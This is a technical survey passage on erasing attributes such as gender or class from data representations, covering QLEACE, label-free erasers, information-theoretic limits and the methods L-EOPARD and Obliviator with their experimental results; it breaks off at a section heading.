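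Altschuler and Boix-Adserà also show a limit to the third point: under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the minimum cost. An efficient eraser may therefore have to make a larger edit than necessary, but it can still achieve independence on the data it was fitted to.

The linear program determines where each vector in the dataset should go, but the designer must still decide how the eraser should treat new vectors. An affine map applies to any vector, which is one reason to look for a version of the problem that affine maps can solve.

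### QLEACE

Instead of independence, Quirke and Belrose require only that every category have the same mean and covariance matrix, which is the condition that guards against quadratic predictors. Their eraser, QLEACE, makes the smallest edit that satisfies this condition when each category's covariance matrix is invertible. Like Oracle LEACE, it requires the category of each vector.

The condition doesn't fix the common mean and covariance, so the designer can choose them to keep the edit small. Quirke and Belrose use a known inequality for this. Moving one distribution onto another takes at least as large an edit as moving a normal distribution with the first one's mean and covariance onto a normal distribution with the second one's. An affine map gives a category the required mean and covariance with exactly this minimum edit. The best common mean and covariance are therefore those of the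 barycentre of the matching normal distributions, and QLEACE applies the corresponding affine map to each category, whatever the shape of its distribution.

QLEACE gives full independence if the categories are normal, as in the running example. It doesn't guarantee independence for other distributions, because it uses only the first two orders of moments and the argument about finite lists of moments applies. For example, it leaves the three narrow peaks unchanged because their mean and variance already match those of the normal distribution.

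QLEACE can also add information about the category. Suppose a pixel is either 0 or 1, and it is 1 in half of the images of cats and a fifth of the images of dogs. With equally many of each, an adversary who sees only this pixel guesses the animal correctly 65% of the time. To give both classes a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.45, QLEACE changes the pixel as follows:

| Original pixel | Cats | Dogs |
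| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.10 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.25 |

The edited value now identifies the animal every time, although no quadratic predictor beats a constant under a convex loss. Quirke and Belrose describe the same effect for whole images. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the possible images fill a cube in a space with one dimension per pixel value. QLEACE turns this cube into a differently shaped box for each class, and a flexible enough network can learn to recognise the boxes.

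An exact barycentre eraser also uses the label, but it leaves no such trace because it matches the whole distributions, not just their means and covariances.

Quirke and Belrose also tried two alternatives. One, ALF-QLEACE (approximate label-free QLEACE), first applies LEACE. It then repeatedly deletes the direction in which some class's covariance matrix differs most from the average, recalculating the matrices each time. Like LEACE, it can't add information about the class, but it leaves some of the differences in covariance.

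The other alternative edits the images directly by numerical optimisation. It lowers a weighted sum of the differences between the class means, the differences between the class covariances, and the distance from the original images, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. This produces an edited dataset but no eraser for new images.

### Experiments with images

Quirke and Belrose tested whether neural networks can still learn to classify images after an eraser has removed the simplest differences between the classes. Here Z is the image's class, which is what the network is supposed to learn, so a perfect eraser would leave the network nothing to learn from. They used the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFARNet, and Street View House Numbers (SVHN).

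On all three datasets, they trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are fully connected networks, and LeNets, an early type of convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, they also trained two modern image classifiers, ConvNeXt V2 and Swin V2. They varied the width and depth of the networks and averaged the results over five random seeds.

They measured difficulty by the *prequential minimum description length* (MDL). To compute it, one trains a network on larger and larger parts of the dataset and takes the area under the curve of cross-entropy on separate validation images against the amount of training data. A higher MDL means the network needs more data to learn the classes or learns them less well.

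The numerical results are for CIFAR-10 after rescaling every pixel coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1:

| Network | Unedited | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | Direct optimisation | QLEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLP | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

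For the MLP, QLEACE raised the MDL by 60%, about three times as much as LEACE did. For ConvNeXt V2, it lowered the MDL to a third of its original value, so an edit meant to hide the classes made them much easier to learn.

Quirke and Belrose call this *backfiring*. In the CIFAR-10 learning curves for the two modern networks, QLEACE slowed early learning more than any other eraser. After about 16 epochs (passes through the training data), the loss dropped sharply and ended lower than for networks trained on the original images. Swin V2 took so long to reach this drop that its MDL was still higher than without an edit. This pattern fits the evidence that networks learn from means and covariances first.

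Backfiring occurred in modern networks and also, on CIFARNet, in all the MLPs with two or three layers. Quirke and Belrose conclude that even simple networks can use the information that QLEACE adds to some datasets. They don't report backfiring on SVHN.

An edit can lower the loss by making existing information easier to learn, so a lower loss doesn't prove that an eraser has added information. ALF-QLEACE seems to do this. It begins with LEACE and then removes more, yet in most of the experiments it slowed learning less than LEACE alone. Quirke and Belrose suspected that deleting the directions with the largest variance partly normalises the images, which helps training. They tested this by rescaling the pixels beforehand, but the results were ambiguous. In the table, ALF-QLEACE slows the MLP and LeNet more than LEACE does after rescaling, but it still slows ConvNeXt V2 and Swin V2 less.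 For Swin V2, the difference is well within the reported uncertainty of 1.20.

This kind of help is probably too small to explain the result for ConvNeXt V2, and added information about the class is the more likely cause. ALF-QLEACE, which can't add such information, lowered the MDL only from 5.09 to 4.92, while QLEACE lowered it to 1.67.

Direct optimisation raised the MDL of every type of network. But it was less effective than QLEACE for the plain feedforward networks, which Quirke and Belrose take as a sign that some of the quadratic information may have survived.

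LEACE was the most predictable of the four. It raised both the MDL and the final loss by similar amounts for every type of network on all three datasets. Widening the networks beyond about 500 to 1,000 neurons didn't reduce the effect. But the networks still learned from the edited images, so giving the classes equal means slowed learning without hiding the class. Quirke and Belrose recommend LEACE for making a feature harder to learn and advise caution with every form of quadratic erasure they tested.

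## What can survive when the eraser sees only the representation

The barycentre eraser needs the category of every vector it edits, but a deployed system usually receives only the vector. Guessing the category from the vector doesn't solve this. In the running example of two normals, the best guess is Z = 0 when |X| is below 1.36 and Z = 1 otherwise. An eraser that uses this guess multiplies X by 1.5 below the cut-off and by 0.75 above it. After this edit, the best classifier is still right about 63% of the time, down from 66%.

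A label-free eraser can always achieve independence by returning the same vector for every input, but this discards all information about X. Whether it can achieve independence and still keep some of that information depends on the joint distribution of X and Z.

### A score with the same average in every category

A label-free eraser can make X′ independent of Z and still keep some information about X exactly when there is a bounded, non-constant score f(X) whose average is the same in every category.

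Suppose X′ is independent of Z but not of X. Then for some event A, the probability f(x) = P(X′ in A | X = x) varies with x. The average of f in category z is P(X′ in A | Z = z), which is the same for every z, so f is a score of the required kind.

Conversely, if such a score exists, subtracting its common average and rescaling gives a function f with values between −½ and ½. The eraser can then output 1 with probability ½ + f(x) and 0 otherwise. In every category, the output is 1 with probability ½, so it is independent of Z but still carries information about x.

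Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2017), in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications*, use this biased coin to prove the result when X and Z take finitely many values. They warn that the result may fail for infinite sets. The coin's probability must stay between 0 and 1, so the score has to be bounded, as every score on a finite set is.

They also measure how close the data comes to meeting the condition. Among scores with mean 0 and variance 1, they look for the one whose category averages have the smallest mean square. If X has no more values than Z has categories, this minimum is the *smallest principal inertia component* of X and Z, and it is zero exactly when a suitable score exists.

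### When nothing survives

Let Z be a fair coin and X a single bit that equals Z with probability 0.9. A score has only two values, f(0) and f(1), and its average must be some number c in both categories:

0.9 f(0) + 0.1 f(1) = c when Z = 0,

0.1 f(0) + 0.9 f(1) = c when Z = 1.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.8 (f(0) − f(1)) = 0, so f(0) = f(1). Any output that is independent of Z is therefore also independent of X. The same is true if X equals Z with probability 0.51. X then carries only 0.0003 bits of information about Z, but a label-free eraser still has to destroy all of X to make its output independent of Z.

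The other impossible case has a continuous attribute, such as a rescaled age. Let X be normal with variance 1 and mean Z, where Z ranges over an interval. If f(X) has average c for every z in the interval, then

∫ (f(x) − c) e^{−x²/2} e^{zx} dx = 0 for every such z.

The left-hand side is a Laplace transform, which is analytic in z because f is bounded. An analytic function that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere, and the transform determines the function inside the integral. So f(x) = c for almost every x, and again nothing survives.

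Statisticians study this problem with z as an unknown parameter. They call a function of the data *ancillary* if its distribution doesn't depend on the parameter, so a label-free eraser that achieves independence has to produce an ancillary function of X. A family of distributions is *boundedly complete* if constants are the only bounded functions with the same average at every parameter value. In 1955 Debabrata Basu proved that an ancillary statistic is independent of any boundedly complete *sufficient* statistic, meaning one that contains all the data's information about the parameter. X is trivially sufficient for itself, so if its family is boundedly complete, every ancillary function of X is independent of X, which is possible only if the function is constant.

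Rassouli and Gündüz (2017), in *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation*, prove a similar result for two jointly normal numbers. If X and Z have any non-zero correlation, an output computed from X without access to Z can be independent of Z only if it is also independent of X. Oracle LEACE, which uses Z, needs a much smaller edit because jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. If both variables have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.1, the oracle's mean squared edit is 0.01, compared with 1, the whole variance of X, for an eraser without access to Z.

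More of a representation can survive when it has more coordinates. If X has 768 coordinates that are jointly normal with a single number Z, LEACE deletes one direction, and its output is fully independent of Z. In this case, the designer loses only one of the 768 directions to the impossibility result.

Near independence may also be easy where exact independence is impossible. When X is normal with variance 1 and mean Z, the fractional part of X is almost uniform whatever Z is. For any two values of Z, the total variation distance between the distributions of the fractional part is below four parts in a billion. An eraser could safely output this fractional part, but few applications need the fine digits of a noisy number.

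### When something always survives

If Z has k categories, requiring f(X) to have the same average in each one imposes k − 1 equations on the values of f. When X takes more than k values, these equations always have a non-constant solution, so a label-free eraser can keep some information about X.

The information the eraser keeps may be of little use. Suppose X consists of two bits that each copy Z with probability 0.9, with independent errors. The values 01 and 10 each have probability 0.09 for either value of Z. The eraser can leave these values unchanged and merge 00 with 11, which keeps 0.86 of the 1.68 bits of information in X. But the output shows only whether the copies disagree and, if so, which one is 1, so it describes the copying errors.

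Calmon and colleagues show that when the leak can't be zero, pooling many people's data can make it very small. For the single bit that copies Z, the smallest principal inertia component is 0.64. For ten independent people it is 0.64¹⁰, or about 0.012, and the smallest achievable ratio of leaked to retained information is at most this value. One possible output is the parity of the ten bits (whether an even or odd number of them are 1). It carries one bit of information about the data and only 0.008 bits about the ten attributes, but it carries no information about any one person's bit.

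If Z has finitely many categories and X is continuous, meaning that no single value has positive probability in any category, the eraser doesn't need coin tosses either. Each event A has a list of k probabilities, one for each category. Lyapunov's convexity theorem of 1940 implies that these lists form a convex set. The set contains a list of zeros, from the empty event, and a list of ones, from the certain event, so it also contains their midpoint. Some event A therefore has probability ½ in every category, and whether X is in A is one bit independent of Z. The designer can halve A and its complement in the same way to get a second bit, and can continue indefinitely.

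When the representation X is normal with mean Z, an eraser that sees only X can keep some information while making its output independent of Z if Z is 0 or 1, but it can keep none if Z ranges over an interval. If Z is age, a designer can let some information survive by rounding ages to ten brackets, but the guarantee of independence then covers only the bracket. The output may still reveal whether someone is at the top or the bottom of it.

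Lyapunov's theorem doesn't provide a way to find A. In the running example, A is easy to find because X is symmetric around 0 in both categories, so its sign is 1 or −1 with probability ½ each, whatever Z is. To keep the output close to X, the eraser can multiply the sign by the average of |X|, about 1.20. The mean squared edit is then 2.5 − 1.20², or about 1.07, compared with 0.25 for an eraser that sees the labels and 2.5 for discarding everything.

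A closer independent output exists. Suppose the eraser keeps the sign but sets the output's size to 1.06 when |X| is below 0.43 or between 1.36 and 2.76, and to 1.33 otherwise. Each size is almost equally likely in both categories, and exact cut-offs would make the probabilities equal. The edit falls to about 1.05. The improvement is small because every output value must still combine small values of |X|, which suggest Z = 0, with large ones, which suggest Z = 1.

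### Finding the best label-free eraser

Rassouli and Gündüz show how to find the best label-free eraser when X takes finitely many values and the designer knows its joint distribution with Z. The items that the eraser sends to each value of its output X′ have their own distribution over the original values of X. X′ is independent of Z exactly when each of these groups of items contains the categories of Z in the same proportions as the whole population.

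The designer first lists the basic blends, those that aren't mixtures of other permitted blends. With k categories, a basic blend contains at most k values of X. A linear program then weights these blends so that they add up to the distribution of X with the smallest possible loss. The loss can be the information lost about X or the mean squared edit. For the squared edit, the output for each blend is its mean.

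In the earlier example where X is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, Z is 1 in 80% of the odd cases and 20% of the even ones. Every basic blend contains one even and one odd value in equal parts and has a variance of at least 0.25, so no label-free eraser can make its output independent of Z with a mean squared edit below 0.25. Free Form LEACE, whose output happens to be independent of Z here, reached this minimum.

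Removing a small dependence can require discarding much more information than the dependence involves. In one of Rassouli and Gündüz's examples, the data has four values and holds 1.75 bits, of which only about 0.13 concern the attribute. The best independent output keeps about 0.9 bits and loses more than 0.8. The smallest mean squared edit that achieves independence is 0.24, compared with 1.11 for discarding everything. This edit uses a different set of blends from the output that keeps the most information.

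The first step may be slow when there are many categories. With 1,000 values, there are at most 499,500 basic blends for two categories, but the limit rises to about 10³⁸ for 18.

Rassouli and Gündüz also solve a continuous example. X is uniform between 0 and 1 in one category and between 0 and 2 in the other. If the categories are equally common, the best eraser adds 0.25 to values below 1 and subtracts 0.75 from the rest. The result is uniform between 0.25 and 1.25 in both categories.

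The table compares the mean squared edits needed for full independence.

| Example | With labels | From X alone | Discarding everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bit that equals Z with probability 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Four equally likely values | 0.15 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Uniform up to 1 or up to 2 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Two normals with mean 0 | 0.25 | 1.05 or less | 2.5 |
| Jointly normal, correlation 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

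### The ceiling on retained information

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* measures what survives by the mutual information between X′ and X. The chain rule for mutual information gives

I(X′; X) = I(X′; Z) + I(X′; X | Z) − I(X′; Z | X).

If X′ is independent of Z, the first term on the right is zero. The last term is zero for every label-free eraser, because its output depends on Z only through X. So

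I(X′; X) = I(X′; X | Z) ≤ H(X | Z),

where H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known. An eraser reaches this ceiling exactly when X′ and Z together determine X. (A conditional autoencoder pursues the same goal by training a decoder to rebuild X from a code and Z.)

The ceiling, H(X | Z), may be far above what is possible. For the bit X that equals Z with probability 0.9, the ceiling is 0.47 bits, but the two equations show that an output independent of Z keeps no information about X.

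For continuous data the ceiling is infinite, so the measure is uninformative. In the uniform example, the designer can divide each of the ranges 0 to 1 and 1 to 2 into M equal cells, number the cells in each range from 1 to M, and output only the number of the cell containing X. Rassouli and Gündüz show that this output is independent of Z, so it doesn't help anyone tell whether X is above 1, yet it keeps log₂ M bits. With a million cells in each range, that is about 20 bits.

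If the designer accepts some leakage, the question becomes how small I(X′; Z) can be when X′ must keep at least u bits about X. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* calls this minimum the *erasure funnel*, ε(u), and takes its bounds from Calmon and colleagues:

max(0, u − H(X | Z)) ≤ ε(u) ≤ u · I(X; Z) / H(X).

The lower bound follows from the chain rule. A simple eraser achieves the upper bound by returning X unchanged with probability u/H(X) and a blank otherwise. An eraser better suited to the data can often leak less than this random blanking, although the 2025 paper at one point describes the upper bound as the minimum leak.

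Calmon and colleagues give examples at both extremes. If X is a pair (Z, W) with W independent of Z, the eraser can output W alone, which reaches the ceiling without leaking anything about Z. If X is a function of Z, such as a coarser version of the same label, any information the eraser keeps about X is also information about Z.

### Perfect erasure functions

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* constructs erasers it calls *perfect erasure functions*. Besides finite data, it assumes that X has more values than Z has categories and that the categories have *disjoint supports*, meaning no vector occurs in more than one category.

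The paper's feasibility lemma comes from Calmon and colleagues. Useful erasure is possible if X has more values than Z has categories, or if the smallest principal inertia component is zero. The paper assumes the first condition, so its erasers can always keep some information about X.

Disjoint supports are a strong assumption, because if no vector belongs to two categories, X determines Z. The eraser can then look up each vector's category and act as an oracle eraser, so the impossible cases above don't arise. The assumption is reasonable for a fixed vocabulary in which every word has one gender label, but it doesn't hold in the running example, where any value of X can come from either category.

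The construction is simplest when the categories have the same list of probabilities, even if those probabilities belong to different vectors. Suppose the data consists of four equally likely words, "king", "uncle", "queen" and "aunt", and Z is gender. The eraser can map "king" and "queen" to one output and "uncle" and "aunt" to another. The output is independent of gender and keeps one of the two bits in X, the most that any output independent of gender can keep here.

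By this measure, any other one-to-one matching is just as good. The eraser could pair "king" with "aunt" and "uncle" with "queen" and still keep one bit, but nobody could then tell from the output whether a word was royal. A designer who wants the output to remain useful needs another criterion for choosing the matching, such as how far each vector moves.

When the lists of probabilities differ, the paper's method maps every category to a common distribution Q, using randomness where necessary. For a category with distribution P, each such mapping is a *coupling*, a joint distribution of original and edited vectors. The information a coupling keeps within the category is H(P) + H(Q) minus the coupling's entropy, so the best coupling has the lowest entropy. Finding it is NP-hard, but for two distributions a greedy algorithm comes within 0.53 bits of the minimum.

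The designer must also choose Q. The paper tries each category's distribution and a candidate from Bayesian optimisation, a search method for functions that take a lot of compute to evaluate. It keeps whichever scores best, which is often one of the category distributions.

The paper says that the ceiling is out of reach when the lists differ. Its argument covers only deterministic erasers, and a randomised eraser can reach the ceiling. Suppose the categories are equally common, x₁ and x₂ each make up half of category 0, and x₃ and x₄ make up 75% and 25% of category 1. The eraser has three outputs:

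| Vector | Chance of a | Chance of b | Chance of c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| x₃ | ⅔ | ⅓ | 0 |
| x₄ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In both categories, the outputs a, b and c have probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼, so the output is independent of Z. The category and the output together determine the vector, so the eraser keeps the full H(X | Z), about 0.91 bits. If Q were the distribution of either category, the eraser would keep at most 0.66 bits.

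The same method works for any number of categories with disjoint supports. Each category's probabilities form segments laid end to end on a line of length 1, and the boundaries from all the categories together cut the line into pieces. The eraser randomly assigns each vector to one of the pieces inside its segment, with probability proportional to the piece's length. Under the paper's assumptions, a randomised eraser can therefore always reach the ceiling.

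### Experiments with perfect erasure functions

The paper first tests its erasers on synthetic data. For each of two categories, it draws a separate finite set of three-dimensional points and samples 10,000 vectors from that set. The points have equal probabilities in one setting, matching Gaussian weights in another, and different distributions for the two categories in a third. The paper estimates leaked and retained information with small neural classifiers, which give a lower bound on the mutual information, and plots the results without tabulating them.

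Perfect erasure functions left no measurable information about the category in any of the three settings. They retained the maximum possible information in the two settings with matching distributions but less than that in the third, where Bayesian optimisation helped slightly. LEACE, iterative nullspace projection and DCA (which optimises the mutual information terms directly) kept a lot of information but leaked the category. The nonlinear erasers FaRM and KRaM removed the category but also much of the other information. The synthetic data satisfies the paper's assumptions by design, so the zero leakage confirms that the construction works but is little evidence of how it would perform on other data.

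The paper then removes gender from GloVe word vectors and religion from OpenAI's 3,072-dimensional embeddings of online comments, which fall into six religious groups. It estimates the distribution of each group by kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump at every sample and adds them up. On both datasets, perfect erasure functions leaked less than every other method. They retained about as much information as FaRM, KRaM and DCA, measured by how well a neural network could rebuild the original vectors. When a toxicity predictor used the edited comment embeddings, its scores depended less on religion and its error rose only slightly.

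These are good results against the networks trained in the paper, but they don't establish independence. The guarantee assumes the true distributions, and density estimates in 3,072 dimensions are unreliable. The algorithm also needs the category of each vector, and it returns edited copies of only the vectors it was given. It has no rule for editing the vector of a new comment, which is the situation label-free erasers are meant for.

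### What independence costs a task

As in the earlier example of nurses, if X′ is independent of the group, the error rates of any classifier on X′ in the two groups add up to at least the difference between the groups' base rates. Zhao and Gordon prove this bound in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. Suppose 70% of one group and 30% of another repay their loans. The error rates in predicting repayment then add up to at least 0.4. If the groups are the same size, no classifier on X′ can be right more than 80% of the time, even if X revealed perfectly who would repay. If one group makes up only 10% of the population, the bound on overall error drops to 4%, but a classifier can reach it only by making all its mistakes in the small group, where it is then wrong 40% of the time.

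The bound applies to oracle erasers too, so it doesn't include the extra cost of working without labels. Let the task label T and the attribute Z be independent fair bits, and let X = T + Z. The base rates are equal, so the bound is zero, and an oracle eraser can subtract Z and keep T perfectly. Without Z, the eraser needs a score with

½ f(0) + ½ f(1) = ½ f(1) + ½ f(2),

which means f(0) = f(2). The output can therefore distinguish only X = 1 from the other two values. This shows whether T and Z differ, which is no help in predicting T. Someone who sees X can predict T with 75% accuracy, but after the edit this falls to 50%.

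That output still keeps one bit of information about X, which is the maximum possible, H(X | Z). An eraser can therefore reach this maximum and still be useless for the task.

### Is general erasure intractable?

*LEACE* conjectures that editing X non-destructively to stop every nonlinear adversary is intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data arose. Belrose and colleagues make this conjecture because they suspect that erasing an attribute Z is at least as hard as extracting it, and encryption could make extraction intractable. But they suggest that if a known algorithm generates the data, the designer may be able to remove Z efficiently by breaking the causal links between Z and X.

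The conjecture depends on the word "non-destructively", which the paper doesn't define. Without that restriction, the designer could return a constant vector, which is easy and stops every adversary. The designer can also erase Z without being able to extract it. If one block of coordinates holds an encrypted copy of Z and the other coordinates are independent of that block and of Z, the designer can delete the block knowing its location but not the key. Erasure becomes as hard as decryption if a single encrypted message contains both Z and something the designer wants to keep in readable form.

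Belrose and colleagues support the claim of intractability empirically by citing nonlinear erasers that don't generalise well from one kernel to another. This evidence is weak because projection in a kernel's feature space doesn't produce independence even when it works as intended. We can therefore infer little about how hard the general problem is from the failure of such projections against other kernels.

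Altschuler and Boix-Adserà's hardness result doesn't settle the matter either, because it concerns the smallest possible edit when the labels are available, whereas the difficulty in the conjecture is how to treat vectors whose category the designer doesn't know.

Perfect erasure functions require the exact distribution of every category. Rassouli and Gündüz's linear program and Calmon and colleagues' biased coin also assume a known joint distribution. All three results fall under the conjecture's exception, so none is a counterexample.

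The amount of detail the designer needs depends on how much leakage is acceptable. Suppose an eraser gives exact independence for a model of the data, and the model of each category is within total variation distance δ of that category's true distribution. On the real data, the distributions of X′ in any two categories are then at most 2δ apart. With δ = 0.01 and two categories, no classifier's balanced accuracy exceeds 51%. But learning a general distribution in hundreds of dimensions to that accuracy takes an impractical amount of data. This is a statistical reason to believe something like the conjecture, even without encryption.

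Even a designer who knows the process completely can't always build a label-free eraser that keeps anything, as the example of the bit that equals Z with probability 0.9 shows. Breaking a causal link, unlike editing X, means generating the data again without the influence of Z. When X = T + Z, anyone who can rerun the process with Z fixed at 0 gets T, but someone who has only X can't recover T, however well they understand the process.

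## Methods that aim at independence and what nonlinear probes still recover

No formula for general data gives an eraser that makes X′ independent of Z, so designers train one. They choose a family of maps, such as small neural networks, and adjust the map to lower a measure of how much X′ depends on Z while keeping as much other information as possible. None of the methods below comes with a proof that the trained map achieves independence, so the evidence comes from probes that researchers train on the edited vectors.

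Most of the tests use two text datasets. *Bias in Bios* has about 400,000 short online biographies. Its attribute is gender, and the task is to predict which of 28 professions a person has. *DIAL* consists of tweets, and its attribute is whether a tweet is in African-American English or Standard American English. The papers call this attribute race, although Simai and colleagues note that the labels are proxies based on dialect rather than self-reported. The task is to predict either a tweet's sentiment (DIAL-Sentiment) or whether it mentions another user (DIAL-Mention).

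A probe's accuracy should be compared with the *majority rate*, the accuracy of always guessing the most common category. This rate is about 54% for gender in the biographies, 50% for race in DIAL-Mention, and 63% for race in DIAL-Sentiment.

### Training against an adversary

An early approach trains the eraser together with a classifier that predicts Z from X′. Each training step updates the classifier's weights to lower its loss. A *gradient reversal layer* flips the sign of the gradient before it reaches the eraser, so the same step updates the eraser's weights to raise that loss. Another term in the objective keeps X′ useful.

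If the classifier were always optimal, its cross-entropy could rise to the trivially attainable loss only when X′ was independent of Z. In practice the classifier is a single network at one point in its training, and the eraser may only have moved the information into a form that network doesn't detect. Simai and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Elazar and Goldberg as finding that classifiers trained afterwards may still recover the attribute. Akbari and colleagues cite the same paper when they note that adversarial removal is often incomplete and that such models can be hard to train.

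Later, KCE and kSAL replaced the adversarial network with a kernel. They erase Z linearly in the kernel's feature space, which doesn't produce independence, and protection against one kernel often failed to carry over to another. FaRM and KRaM instead use rate-distortion theory, the study of how many bits it takes to describe data to a given precision. They spread out the vectors within each category until the categories are hard to tell apart. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger object that the maps these two methods learn are invertible, and that training only brings them close to being non-invertible. An invertible map leaves the representation's mutual information with Z unchanged.

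### L-EOPARD

Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, L-EOPARD, learns an orthogonal projection P that keeps r directions of the representation and deletes the rest. It chooses the r directions so that the edited vectors have the same distribution in every category.

Training adjusts a matrix U with r columns, where P = UUᵀ, to minimise

MMD² + γ‖UᵀU − I‖².

The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is the distance between the average kernel features of two categories. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. For two equally common categories, MMD² is eight times the HSIC defined earlier with the kernel that compares labels. L-EOPARD sums five Gaussian kernels of different widths and, for more than two categories, sums MMD² over all pairs. The γ term keeps the columns of U close to perpendicular and close to length 1. After training, the algorithm replaces UUᵀ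 with the nearest exact projection, which can undo some of the erasure.

The rank r controls the trade-off. If the categories match on a set of directions, they also match on any subset of it, so deleting more directions can only make matching easier. But in some data every direction reveals Z. Suppose X has 768 independent coordinates, each distributed like the running example, with standard deviation 1 when Z = 0 and 2 when Z = 1. The mismatch is the same in every direction, so a projection that keeps even one lets a classifier reach 66% accuracy. A nonlinear eraser could divide X by its length, which preserves the direction of X and makes the result exactly independent of Z.

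L-EOPARD also has a cascaded version, which first applies LEACE with an orthogonal projection and then trains on what is left. Saillenfest and Lemberger added it because the standard version had trouble removing strong linear signals. A characteristic kernel would eventually detect a difference in means, but training stops before MMD reaches zero.

The probes are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) from the scikit-learn library, and results are averaged over five runs. The biography vectors come from BERT. The tweet vectors come from DeepMoji, a smaller network fine-tuned here for sentiment. This version of DIAL has equal numbers of tweets in each dialect.

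| Data and attribute | Eraser | Attribute accuracy | Task accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies, gender (majority 53.5%) | None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| Biographies, gender | FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| Biographies, gender | KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| Biographies, gender | Cascaded L-EOPARD, rank 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Biographies, gender | Cascaded L-EOPARD, rank 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Tweets, race (majority 50%) | None | 88.0% | 75.8% |
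| Tweets, race | FaRM | 53.7% | 73.9% |
| Tweets, race | KRaM | 53.7% | 73.9% |
| Tweets, race | Cascaded L-EOPARD, rank 15 | 57.2% | 70.2% |

At rank 150, L-EOPARD deletes 618 of BERT's 768 directions on the biographies, whereas LEACE deletes one. L-EOPARD kept more profession information than FaRM and KRaM on the biographies but did worse than both on the tweets. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to the limits of a linear map.

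They also removed gender from GloVe word vectors labelled as male-biased, female-biased or neutral. The probe's accuracy fell from 100% to 36.3%, where guessing gives 33.3%. The correlation between the vectors' similarities and human ratings fell only from 0.70 to 0.64, whereas with KRaM it fell to 0.58.

Another result in the same paper shows that the edited vectors still depend on gender, despite a gender accuracy of only 54.1%. Saillenfest and Lemberger trained profession classifiers on these vectors and compared how often the classifiers predicted each profession for women and for men. At rank 50, the absolute differences added up to 0.29 over the 28 professions. Half of this sum, about 0.145, is the total variation distance between the two groups' predictions. Someone who saw only the predicted professions could therefore guess gender with a balanced accuracy of about 57%, and someone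 with the vectors could do at least as well.

### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues call their method Obliviator. It edits the vectors in several rounds, each of which has two steps.

In the *encoder step*, a small neural network maps the round's input Xⁱ to X′. Training minimises

HSIC(X′, Z) − a·HSIC(X′, X) − b·HSIC(X′, Xⁱ) − c·HSIC(X′, Y).

X is the original representation, Y is the task label, and a, b and c are weights. The first term penalises dependence on the attribute, and the others reward dependence on information worth keeping. The supervised version uses Y, while the unsupervised version drops the last term. Akbari and colleagues keep X and Xⁱ even when Y is available. HSIC sums many separate patterns of dependence, so optimisation may discard the weak ones. A pattern that is weak relative to Y may be stronger relative to X.

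In the *eigenvalue step*, the method selects, from the functions f of X′ that have zero covariance with every kernel feature of Z, those with the largest squared covariances with the features of Xⁱ, X and, if available, Y. The leading eigenvectors of a matrix solve this problem exactly on the sample. The values of the selected functions become the input to the next round, which makes the task information easier for the next encoder to find.

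For a categorical Z, the eigenvalue step's constraint only gives each f the same average in every category, which is not enough for independence. In the running example, it would exclude x² but could keep x, from which a classifier can compute x². The next encoder has to remove the dependence that remains. Akbari and colleagues also tried a single encoder without rounds or eigenvalue steps. Both accuracies fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated before gender accuracy had fallen to the majority rate.

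#### Curves of utility against erasure

After each round, Akbari and colleagues train new probes for the attribute and the task, and plot task accuracy against attribute accuracy. A good eraser keeps task accuracy high as attribute accuracy falls. To measure attribute accuracy, they train an MLP with two hidden layers three times and a support vector machine (SVM) with a Gaussian kernel in seven settings, then report the highest of the ten accuracies.

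On unmodified BERT vectors without task labels, the best earlier method left probe accuracy 12 points above the majority rate on DIAL-Mention, 9 on DIAL-Sentiment and 8 on the biographies. Obliviator brought it down to about the majority rate on all three. On the biographies, gender accuracy fell from 99.4% to 70% in 22 seconds, but the drop from 60% to the majority rate took 324 seconds, two thirds of the total time.

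How much task accuracy fell depended on the model. Given task labels and vectors from DeepSeek-LLM-7B, a much larger language model than BERT, Obliviator reduced gender prediction to the majority rate with only a mild loss of profession accuracy. Akbari and colleagues conclude that a steep trade-off reflects how a particular model entangles gender with profession, and not necessarily a real-world link between the two.

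It also depended on the sample. In a controlled test with DeepMoji vectors and no task labels, they varied the share of African-American English among the happy tweets, with the opposite share among the sad ones. The table gives sentiment accuracy before erasure and at the two points where erasure had lowered race accuracy to 65% and 55%.

| African-American English among happy tweets | Before | Race at 65% | Race at 55% |
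| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% |

Some loss is unavoidable when race and sentiment are associated. In the last row, if happy and sad tweets are equally common, Zhao and Gordon's bound limits any classifier on independent vectors to 70% accuracy on tweets with that mix. The measured 57.8% is far below this limit. Akbari and colleagues suspect that a skewed sample also biases the HSIC estimate.

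#### How far to trust the probes

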